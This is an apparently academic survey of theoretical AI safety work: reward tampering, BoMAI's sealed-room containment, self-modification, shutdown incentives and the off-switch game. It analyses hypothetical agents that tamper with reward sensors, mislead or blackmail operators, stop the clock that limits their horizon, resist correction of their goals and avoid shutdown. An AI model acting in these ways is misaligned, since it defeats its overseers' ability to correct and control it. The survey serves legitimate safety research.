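This suggests that an agent might try to keep control even if its reward had nothing to do with a camera, because control keeps more options open. But the theorems don't fill the gaps in the argument about reward. They concern optimal policies in MDPs that the agent already knows, so they don't show whether an uncertain agent would test the sensor hypothesis. They also count reward functions regardless of which ones people would choose or which goals training would produce. The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne doesn't need a claim about most objectives, because it concerns one particular objective, but it does require that the agent be able to win, which no theorem about optimal policies shows.

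### Does a trained system pursue reward at all?

Turner himself objected to arguments of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In practice, reinforcement learning algorithms use rewards to adjust a network during training. The trained network may not represent reward or choose actions in order to get it. One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea compares this to breeding from whichever dog in a litter of ten does best at a task, which doesn't require any of the dogs to know that they are being selected.

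Cohen has two replies. The first is that an agent that isn't trying to get reward is unlikely to get much more of it than any person could. The second concerns agents that have to learn their goal as they work. In an unfamiliar video game, the agent must treat something it observes, perhaps the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. A personal assistant might treat the words "perfect, that's great" in the same way. These observations reach the agent through a physical channel that it can interfere with, whether or not we call them "reward".

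The interviewer also points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a trait only on real lives, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test a policy in situations that have never happened, and can correct it much sooner when something that used to go with reward no longer does.

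The reply about learning on the job is stronger, but it doesn't cover every system. A network that receives no feedback about its goal after training has no such channel to interfere with. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use for some tasks, because they can't find out when they have misunderstood what to do. So the disagreement is partly about how much useful work requires an agent to learn its goal while it acts.

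### Could the prior favour the intended hypothesis?

Assumption 3 fails for some agents, and Cohen gives a chess program as an example. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth, a computer on it, and a memory location that records wins. The program has no use for a model of computers, and it would be hard to test which hypothesis is true by moving pawns. Someone might say that such a program just wants to win. In Cohen's terms, it maximises reward with a very strong prior belief that reward comes from winning.

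The same defence is harder to use for an agent that works in the physical world. Such an agent needs a model of cameras and computers anyway, so the sensor hypothesis adds little complexity. Both hypotheses can share a description of the screen and the camera, and differ only in which of the two determines the reward.

A universal prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. If these are the only two hypotheses and honest work gives a reward of 0.8, testing for $n$ steps therefore stops being worthwhile when the world hypothesis is at least $\log_2(n/4)$ bits shorter. That is about 5 bits for 100 steps, 18 bits for a million steps and 28 bits for a billion. Eighteen bits is a small difference in program length, so designers might be able to create it on purpose. But they would need to know how the agent represents both hypotheses, and even then the prior might give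 more weight to the sensor hypothesis.

One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent during training that paper in front of the camera doesn't count. The operators would need a way to signal this, such as a button that marks a reward as invalid. Cohen points out that the sensor hypothesis can then become "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which is longer but still fits all the training data. Repeating this in different ways might eventually make the sensor hypothesis too complicated for the agent to give it much weight. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that is realistic.

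### BoMAI's sealed room and short episodes

Designers can also make one of the other assumptions false. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent doesn't meet assumption 2, because it avoids unprecedented experiments even when they have a high expected reward. A short horizon makes assumption 4 false, because a test then uses up much of the reward the agent cares about. In the example, an agent with five steps left tests only if the sensor hypothesis has a probability above 0.44.

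*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines short episodes with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step BoMAI displays text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward is 0 for any remaining steps.

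BoMAI learns from all its past episodes but chooses actions only for the reward in the current one. It can influence the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until every reward in the episode is final. A plan to take over the world would therefore not increase its reward, even if the plan worked.

#### Why isolation isn't enough

The sensor hypothesis can also arise inside BoMAI's sealed room. The operator's reward is stored in the computer's memory, and BoMAI might wrongly believe that its true reward is whatever that memory contains, even after the episode is over. This belief would give it a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the correct one.

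Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. Each hypothesis is a program that must compute an episode's observations and rewards using at most $\ell$ memory cells. Between episodes, the program can use unlimited memory to update its model of the outside world. The prior multiplies each program's weight by $\beta^\ell$, with $0 < \beta < 1$, so programs that need more memory during an episode start with less weight. To predict how BoMAI's words will affect its reward through events outside the room, a program has to simulate the outside world as well as the room. The correct program can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, so it should need less memory.

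A hypothesis is *benign* if the rewards of an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign hypotheses approaches 1. Like Mentee, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor act when it expects to learn from the mentor's actions. It eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would.

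#### What the proof depends on

The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true environment. The evidence for this is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better half of agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it doesn't test whether a program that tracks the outside world could save memory in some other way.

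The theorem also doesn't give a value of $\beta$ that is small enough, and a small $\beta$ slows learning. The proof that BoMAI asks the mentor less and less often gives a limit that is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true environment. If the true environment needs 100 cells during an episode, halving $\beta$ makes this limit about $10^{30}$ times larger.

The theorem also does not cover BoMAI's early behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, and that it will learn this before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

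The limit on the agent's planning horizon also has to be enforced reliably. In the interview, Cohen notes that an agent that plans for the next hour might be able to stop the clock that marks the end of the hour. The horizon therefore has to be short compared with the time the agent would need to break the clock, not just the time it would need to take over the world.

BoMAI can still mislead its operator, because it earns reward for convincing answers and not only for correct ones. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing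 after leaving. This depends on the operator recognising which later actions would carry out the threat. The room also limits BoMAI's usefulness, since its answers help people outside only as far as the operator understands them.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

Another remedy is to stop treating the recorded number as the goal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes an agent that calculates utility from its model of the environment, not directly from its observations. Faking an observation then gains the agent nothing if its model includes the fake. An inaccurate model can cause failures, some of them much simpler than tampering. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. Someone also has to specify which states of the model are good, and Cohen says he has seen no convincing way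 to turn an instruction such as "make the world better" into a program that does this.

Tom Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent learn what is good, using the rewards as evidence. In their 2016 model, each state of the world has a true utility that the agent doesn't know, and tampering can make the recorded reward differ from it. The agent predicts the reward in two ways, first from its model of how the world and the sensor work, and then from its beliefs about the true utility. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. If it expects the camera to record 1 after it holds up the paper, but believes the resulting state is worth 0.2, it can't take that action. The designers don't have to list the ways of tampering, but the agent's beliefs about utility have to be good enough to reveal the mismatch.

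With ordinary reward, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the sensor is broken in that state, the agent has nothing to compare the reading with. Everitt and colleagues (2017) address this weakness with richer feedback, which can provide a comparison. For instance, a person elsewhere might tell the agent that a covered camera is worthless. Suppose feedback is unreliable in at most two states, and the agent receives reports about the covered camera from five different states. At least three reports are correct, so the agent can go with the majority. In general, $2q+1$ reports are enough if at most $q$ states give false ones. The designers must know a value for $q$, and the method fails if the agent can corrupt most of the reports.

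In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx similarly proposes that reward signals in general inform an agent about value but don't constitute it. However, an agent that learns its goal from people may gain by influencing what they teach it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* describes an algorithm that asks a user for a password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to give the user the password. It can avoid this incentive if its learning process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning its actions can reveal facts about the correct reward function but can't change them. Learning then resembles Bayesian updating about a fixed fact, such as whether the user knew the password before the algorithm said anything.

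## Whether the agent would change its own goals or program

An agent that can reach the camera or the computer memory that records its reward may also be able to reach its own program. It could then give itself an easier goal, or break the part of the program that pursues its goal.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent agent has a basic drive to preserve its goals. Suppose a program's goal is to win chess games, and it could rewrite itself to no longer have that goal. It would win fewer games after the change, and it judges the change by its current goal, so it keeps that goal.

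This argument depends on two assumptions, that the agent foresees what its changed successor will do and that it judges the successor by its own present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either assumption fails.

### A model of self-modification

In one model of self-modification, every action has two parts. One part affects the world as usual, and the other selects the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that always selects its current policy never modifies itself.

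Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history. A chess program that changes its opening after ten losses may have been following the same policy all along. But a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, because it will now respond differently to the same history.

In a second version of the model, the agent selects a new *utility function* and then follows the best policy for it. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. In the special case of reinforcement learning, the score is the latest reward. The two versions are almost equivalent, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives a score of 1 whenever the agent follows the policy.

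Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any modification at any time, which is more power than a real agent would have. They also assume that the utility function scores only what happens in the world, so a modification does not itself raise or lower utility.

### Three ways to value a modification

Suppose that an action $a$ after history $h$ installs the utility function $u_{\text{new}}$ and the policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$. Let $u_{\text{now}}$ be the utility function the agent has when it decides, $\pi$ its present policy, and $h'$ the history after the next observation. The agent could calculate the value $Q$ of the action in three ways:

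$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:} \quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{new}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right] \\
\text{Ignorant:} \quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right] \\
\text{Realistic:} \quad & Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(h')\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

$V$ is the value of what follows, calculated in the same way. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the whole future with its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that any new policy it adopts will choose its later actions.

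Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command changes the agent's utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose that the agent earns 0.6 per step if it plays well and 0.1 if it doesn't care which moves it makes. The discount factor is 0.9, so the highest possible value is 10. The agent can send the command along with a good move.

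| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of swapping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | swaps |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | keeps |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step after the swap, whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well either way, so it is indifferent to the swap. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the good move it makes now, but it also expects its successor to earn only 0.1 per step by the present standard. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later scores add up to 1, so the realistic agent values the swap at 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

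#### The theorems

Each row of the table corresponds to a theorem. For a hedonistic agent, no policy has a higher value than the one that sets its utility to 1 and keeps it there. Its behaviour after that is less certain. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep its utility at 1, but it might instead not care whether anyone switches it off.

The value an ignorant agent calculates never depends on which policy it selects next, so the agent may modify itself by accident. An ignorant rover would take a slightly shorter route even if that route were certain to wreck its computer. Everitt and colleagues say that agents designed on the dualistic model, in which actions never affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant.

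If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy does as well as the original would have done in the same situation, judged by the original utility function. In the proof, if a successor policy would act badly after some observation, choosing it has a lower expected value than keeping the current policy, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. Choosing that successor is therefore not optimal, and the same argument applies to each later choice of successor. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

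Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that such an agent has at least one optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. But an ignorant agent has one too, because it is indifferent to self-modification. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties between them.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. By "harmless" they mean only that the agent keeps pursuing its original goal. If that goal is to maximise the latest reward, a chess agent that meets both conditions won't replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report wins.

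The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. A real agent would have to learn this, and a bad modification can do permanent damage. A commenter in *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a discussion on LessWrong, suspects that an agent without strong initial assumptions could succeed only if self-modification were difficult, because otherwise it might make itself useless before it knew enough to protect itself. AIXI has the further problem that none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

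### When the environment can read or rewrite the code

In these theorems, only the agent can change its program. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents whose code is part of the environment. In their paper *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the environment can read the code but not change it. Reading the code is enough for the environment to make an offer that depends on what the agent turns itself into.

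In the *Simpleton Gambit*, as LessWrong explains it, an agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts, including a realistic agent whose goal is reward, because the goal counts the reward and not the agent's ability to act. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step, the offer is 1 per step, and a false offer would leave it with nothing. It accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 80% likely to be genuine. An agent can therefore be certain to preserve its goal and still give up its intelligence.

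Ring and Orseau went further in the paper that introduced the delusion box, and let the environment as well as the agent rewrite the agent's code. The code is stored in the environment but runs on an infinitely fast computer outside it. At each step the agent proposes the next version of its code, and the environment returns the version that will run. The agent calculates values on the realistic assumption that the returned code will choose its later actions.

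#### Reward seekers that act like survivors

Ring and Orseau compare their agents with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 as long as its code remains unchanged and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reinforcement learner with a delusion box can come to behave exactly like the survival agent.

They show this for a simple case in which the environment can replace the learner only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. Until then, the learner keeps the box set to a reward of 1. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so it has the same utility and the same best policy as the survival agent.

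Whether the learner has a reason to defend its code depends on what the replacement would do. If the simpleton also kept the box set to 1, the learner would lose nothing by the change. The argument also assumes that the learner already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect that a learner without this knowledge would eventually behave the same way, but they don't prove it.

The threat of alteration affects the other agents differently:

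- *The goal-seeking agent* may first look for somewhere safe to use the box. It could do this by hiding, by removing threats or by negotiating.
- *The prediction-seeking agent* can't see threats while it uses the box, but if it looks at the world, it will make prediction errors.
- *The knowledge-seeking agent* also protects its code, because it needs its intelligence to find informative actions. But surviving isn't enough to give it utility, so it has to go on investigating the world.

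The survival agent explores only as far as it expects to be safe, and in some environments it stops exploring permanently. If one action deletes its code for a single step, for example, the agent may never try that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

In all these models, the agent's program still runs on a computer outside the environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops this assumption and lets the environment compute the agent too. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) defines a spectrum of intermediate cases, starting from AIXI, and classifies the shortcuts to high reward that such agents can exploit.

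### When the environment can alter the memory

A policy chooses actions based on the history, so changing an agent's memory can change its behaviour without altering its goal or code. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect such a change to its memory.

The agent can sometimes detect a false memory by checking whether it would have taken each remembered action, given the observations it remembers from before that action. If it wouldn't have, the memory is false.

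But the environment can get around this check. It lets the agent act for ten steps, deletes the last five from its memory, changes the last remaining observation, and continues from there. Every remembered action is one that the agent would have taken, so the check finds nothing. The agent forgets half of what it does, while the environment learns how the agent acts in situations it doesn't remember.

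An agent with a reliable clock would detect this trick, because its memory would contain too few steps. The environment would then have to invent a false past of the right length, which requires predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can do this indefinitely to a reinforcement learner, because its behaviour may become predictable once it stops exploring. A knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable like this, so they expect that the environment could deceive it only a finite number of times. They acknowledge that their argument does not rule out a systematic way for the environment to rewrite a true history into a false but consistent one.

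#### An advantage for random behaviour

An agent that knows its environment and has a reliable memory never needs to act at random to get the highest expected reward. Orseau and Ring prove that it may need to if the environment controls its memory.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps. The environment records the agent's action at step 2. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes the other action. If the agent repeats the recorded action, the environment gives no reward and resets the agent's memory to the same state again. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same memory state, so it never gets a reward. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin gets a reward half the time.

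#### An agent that doubts its memory

An agent that knows its memory may be false can't be sure what it has done or how long it has existed. To choose an action, it needs to know how likely each environment was to produce its current memory. That likelihood depends on the agent's earlier actions, which depended on earlier memories that it may have lost.

Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by averaging over all the actions the agent could have taken. They give a memory state $m$ the probability

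$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\, f_{q,t}(m)$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, and $f_{q,t}(m)$ is the fraction of all action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ would leave the agent with memory $m$. The weights $\gamma_t$ add up to $\Gamma$ and favour earlier times, because no distribution can treat infinitely many times equally. The choice of these weights is somewhat arbitrary, and Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no single correct way to assign such probabilities.

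### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether an agent that is nearly perfect would stay nearly as good. They used the same model of self-modification and considered agents that make slightly suboptimal choices, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too heavily.

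Only suboptimal choices can do increasing damage over time. Suppose that the agent's policy has a value at most ε below the best possible at the start. A loss of δ that begins at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so on average the loss from step $t$ onwards can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

which grows exponentially until the agent has nothing more to lose. The table gives the bounds for γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10:

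| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of its choices is up to 0.01 too low at the start | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Tětek and colleagues show that the first row can happen, using a chain of policies in which each one selects the next. The first 66 policies earn full utility, and every policy from step 67 onwards earns none. Measured from the start, the agent loses less than 0.01 of a possible 10 in utility by choosing this chain.

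The damage can also come sooner, because the bound is an average over histories. With the same numbers, the agent could choose a successor that behaves well except after an observation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. If that observation comes at the first step, the agent fails completely from the second step on.

Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way, because the agent judges every successor by the same slightly wrong standard. It never chooses one that looks worse, so its later policies are no further from the truth than its first. The loss can still be large from the beginning. If the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, it can lose up to about 87 of a possible 100, because it may accept a bad long-term future in return for a small early gain.

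#### How worrying is this?

If the designers care about step 67 as little as a discount factor of 0.9 implies, nothing has gone wrong. Tětek and colleagues think designers would more likely use discounting for convenience, for example because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. The agent's neglect of later steps would then harm something the designers care about.

Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best value at every step. But a fixed policy that works for 66 steps and then stops has the same value at the start, without any self-modification. The unmodified agent is protected because it re-evaluates its options at every step. Self-modification is dangerous here because the agent can replace the program that re-evaluates its options with one that doesn't.

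These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate. They assume that each error has a strict size limit, that the agent can make any modification, and that no human corrects it. They suggest studying random errors, as well as agents that know they can make mistakes and might therefore be more reluctant to modify themselves.

#### Requiring a proof

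One safeguard is to let the agent modify itself only if it can prove that the change is beneficial. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a design for an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code on this condition. The proof would have to cover how the modified agent behaves, including how it approves further changes.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains why it is difficult for an agent to judge changes to its own program. Logic limits how far a formal system can reason about itself. If the agent has too much power to trust its own reasoning, its formal system becomes inconsistent, and it may approve obviously bad modifications. If it has too little, it can't approve even obviously good ones.

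In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard instead proposes that an agent learn a model of its own calculations of future value. This doesn't require a proof, but a learned model can be wrong, so the agent could again make small mistakes when choosing its successors.

### A stable goal also resists correction

Designers would want a realistic agent if they were sure they had given it the right goal. If they had made a mistake, the same stability would make it harder to correct.

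Suppose the designers of the chess agent realise they wanted it to teach beginners, not beat them. If they corrected its goal, the agent would often let its opponent win and would earn only 0.1 per step by its old goal. A realistic agent therefore values the correction at 1.5 and keeping its present goal at 6, as it did when it considered setting its utility to 1. It would give up to 4.5 units of utility to prevent the change. It counts only how well its successor would serve the present goal, so it rates a repair as low as a malfunction with the same effect.

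Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent will resist other people's attempts to change its goals or program, but their theorems don't cover this case because only the agent can make such changes in their model. Whether an agent would resist in practice depends on what it would lose by resisting and how likely the resistance is to succeed.

An ignorant agent wouldn't resist changes to its code, because it expects to keep following its present policy whatever the designers do. For the same reason, it wouldn't take care to avoid damaging itself.

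Goal preservation can also interfere with learning. If a realistic agent's utility function is designed to change as it learns what people want, the agent will prefer to stop learning, because a successor with different values would do worse by its current utility function. This problem doesn't arise if the utility function stays fixed and learning changes only the agent's beliefs about what people want, because better beliefs help it pursue the same goal.

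Thompson sampling explores more than is Bayes-optimal, which usually lowers the agent's expected utility. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may therefore modify itself to stop exploring. By the same reasoning, an agent that could edit Mentee's rule for deferring to a mentor would remove the rule whenever it expected to do better by acting alone. To prevent this, designers would have to give the agent beliefs or a utility function that make it expect to gain from the mentor's help.

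## Shutdown, death and deference to human overseers

The simplest way to stop an agent with the wrong goal is to switch it off. Whether the agent would resist depends on the value it assigns to a future in which it no longer acts. Value is defined as a sum of rewards, and an agent that is no longer running receives none, so it isn't obvious what that value should be. AIXI's universal prior implies an answer, although nobody designed it to.

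### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some programs stop producing output, for instance because they get stuck in an endless loop. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so the mixture has to include them. If programs with 10% of the agent's belief fall silent after its next action, the probabilities of everything it might observe next add up to only 0.9. In general, the missing probability after history $h$ and action $a$ is

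$$L_\xi(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \xi(e \mid h, a)$$

where $e$ is the next observation and reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent needs an observation and a reward before it can choose its next action, so if none arrive, it never acts again.

A value-maximising agent provably behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a permanent state with a reward of 0, because no reward and a reward of 0 both add nothing to the expected sum. The agent can therefore take its own death into account without representing it explicitly.

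### Why adding a constant changes the agent's choice

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change how an agent behaves, but it does here because the implicit reward for death stays at 0.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has three options. A safe job gives a reward of 0.8 at every step. A risky job gives a reward of 1, but at each step there is a 2% chance that the agent dies before it gets the reward. The third option is to die immediately.

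| Change to every reward | Safe job | Risky job | Immediate death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0 | risky job |
| add 1 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 0 | safe job |
| subtract 2 | −1.20 | −0.83 | 0 | death |

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action as soon as one is available. The usual reward range of 0 to 1 makes death the worst possible outcome, while a range of −1 to 0 makes it the best. Designers can avoid this effect by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it by the same amount as the other rewards.

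Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, and so would not improve itself further. Nobody would have to define a forbidden level of ability or check whether the agent had reached it. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk, and that a safe way for it to self-destruct would be hard to design. Without one, the agent might provoke people into destroying it.

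### What an agent learns from surviving

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Both predict the same observations and rewards, but under one the agent has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and under the other it is safe. Survival is slightly more probable under the safe hypothesis, so each step the agent survives shifts weight toward it. After 100 steps the risky hypothesis has a weight of 27%, and after 1,000 steps 0.004%. Only the agent's death could shift weight back toward the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that.

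Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero for the actions it takes, even if the true environment is risky. At a 1% risk of death per step, only about one agent in 23,000 would survive 1,000 steps, so survival is good evidence of safety. If the risk stayed at 1% forever, no agent would survive long enough to reach the limit in the theorem. The result matters more for risks that are small or decline over time. An agent that has worked for years without anyone pressing its off switch will expect nobody to press it, even if the operators plan to.

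The agent doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. If it never steps off a cliff, it may always believe that the fall would kill it, just as the dogmatic agent keeps its belief about disobedience by never testing it.

### The gap as ignorance

A program that stops producing output may just be a poor predictor, and its stopping may have nothing to do with the agent's death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of dying. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and each assigns the missing probability to possible futures differently.

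To choose an action, the agent needs a single value. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up properly. For the mixtures considered here and any bounded utility $u$, it equals the lowest expected utility over the set:

$$\oint u \, d\xi = \min_{p \in \text{Core}(\xi)} \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

where $\text{Core}(\xi)$ is the set of distributions that give every event at least the probability that $\xi$ gives it.

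Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.8 with probability 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 of probability is missing. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the expected reward could be anything from 0.72 to 0.82, and the Choquet integral gives 0.72. The death interpretation also gives 0.72, because 0 is the lowest possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two methods agree whenever rewards are non-negative and can be 0.

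Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the value under the death interpretation to −0.18, since the missing part still counts as 0. The Choquet integral gives −0.28, exactly 1 less than before, because the missing part now counts as −1. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the Choquet value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. In the table above, if the original rewards ranged from 0 to 1, the agent would take the risky job in all three rows.

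The interpretation can also decide whether the agent takes a risk at all. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2 there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends without a reward. Step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on how the agent treats the missing probability:

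- If it means death, action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent avoids it.
- If it means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. Action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent takes it.
- If the agent ignores the missing part and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, action 2 is worth 2.

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and that there might be a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. They also show how to give AIXI a general utility function, which can assign any utility to a history that ends. Designers who want the missing probability to mean death or shutdown could then choose the utility of that outcome instead of accepting the default of 0.

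Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected value is low. They use a default of 0 for missing rewards, and note that the much harsher default of −L would be a case of the Choquet integral.

### The off-switch game

So far, we have treated shutdown as an accident. But a person who reaches for the off switch usually has a reason, and the agent could take the attempt as evidence that it was about to do something bad.

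*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models shutdown as a game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which has a utility of 0; or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off.

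Suppose the action is good (+1) with probability 0.6 and bad (−1) otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the human always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6. If the human errs with probability ε, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4\,\varepsilon = 0.6 - \varepsilon$$

so the robot defers if ε is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 0.9 and waiting 0.95 − ε, and it defers only if ε is below 0.05.

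For any confidence $p$ of at least one half, acting is worth $2p-1$ and waiting $p-\varepsilon$, so the robot defers when

$$\varepsilon < 1-p$$

The right-hand side is the robot's own probability of making a mistake by acting. It therefore defers to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it would. (If $p$ is below one half, its best guess is to switch itself off, and it defers when ε is below $p$.)

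This rule assumes that a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. If a bad action loses 10 instead of 1, a robot that is 95% confident its action is good values acting at 0.45 and waiting at 0.95 − 1.45ε, where ε is the human's error rate. It therefore defers to a human who errs up to about 34% of the time. When the possible harm is large, even a confident robot can have a strong reason to ask.

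#### When deference pays

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good, as if it could test an unknown lever without losing any reward. A robot that is already certain about the action learns nothing useful this way, so it has no reason to prefer waiting, and it prefers not to wait if the human might make the wrong decision.

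The argument also needs the human's decision to depend on the utility of the action. If the human flips a coin, waiting is worth 0.1 in the first example, less than the 0.2 from acting. When the robot's belief about the utility $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

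where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action with utility $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to the true utility. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has poor judgement. The formula gives the same answer, but it would also lead an overconfident car to ignore a competent adult.

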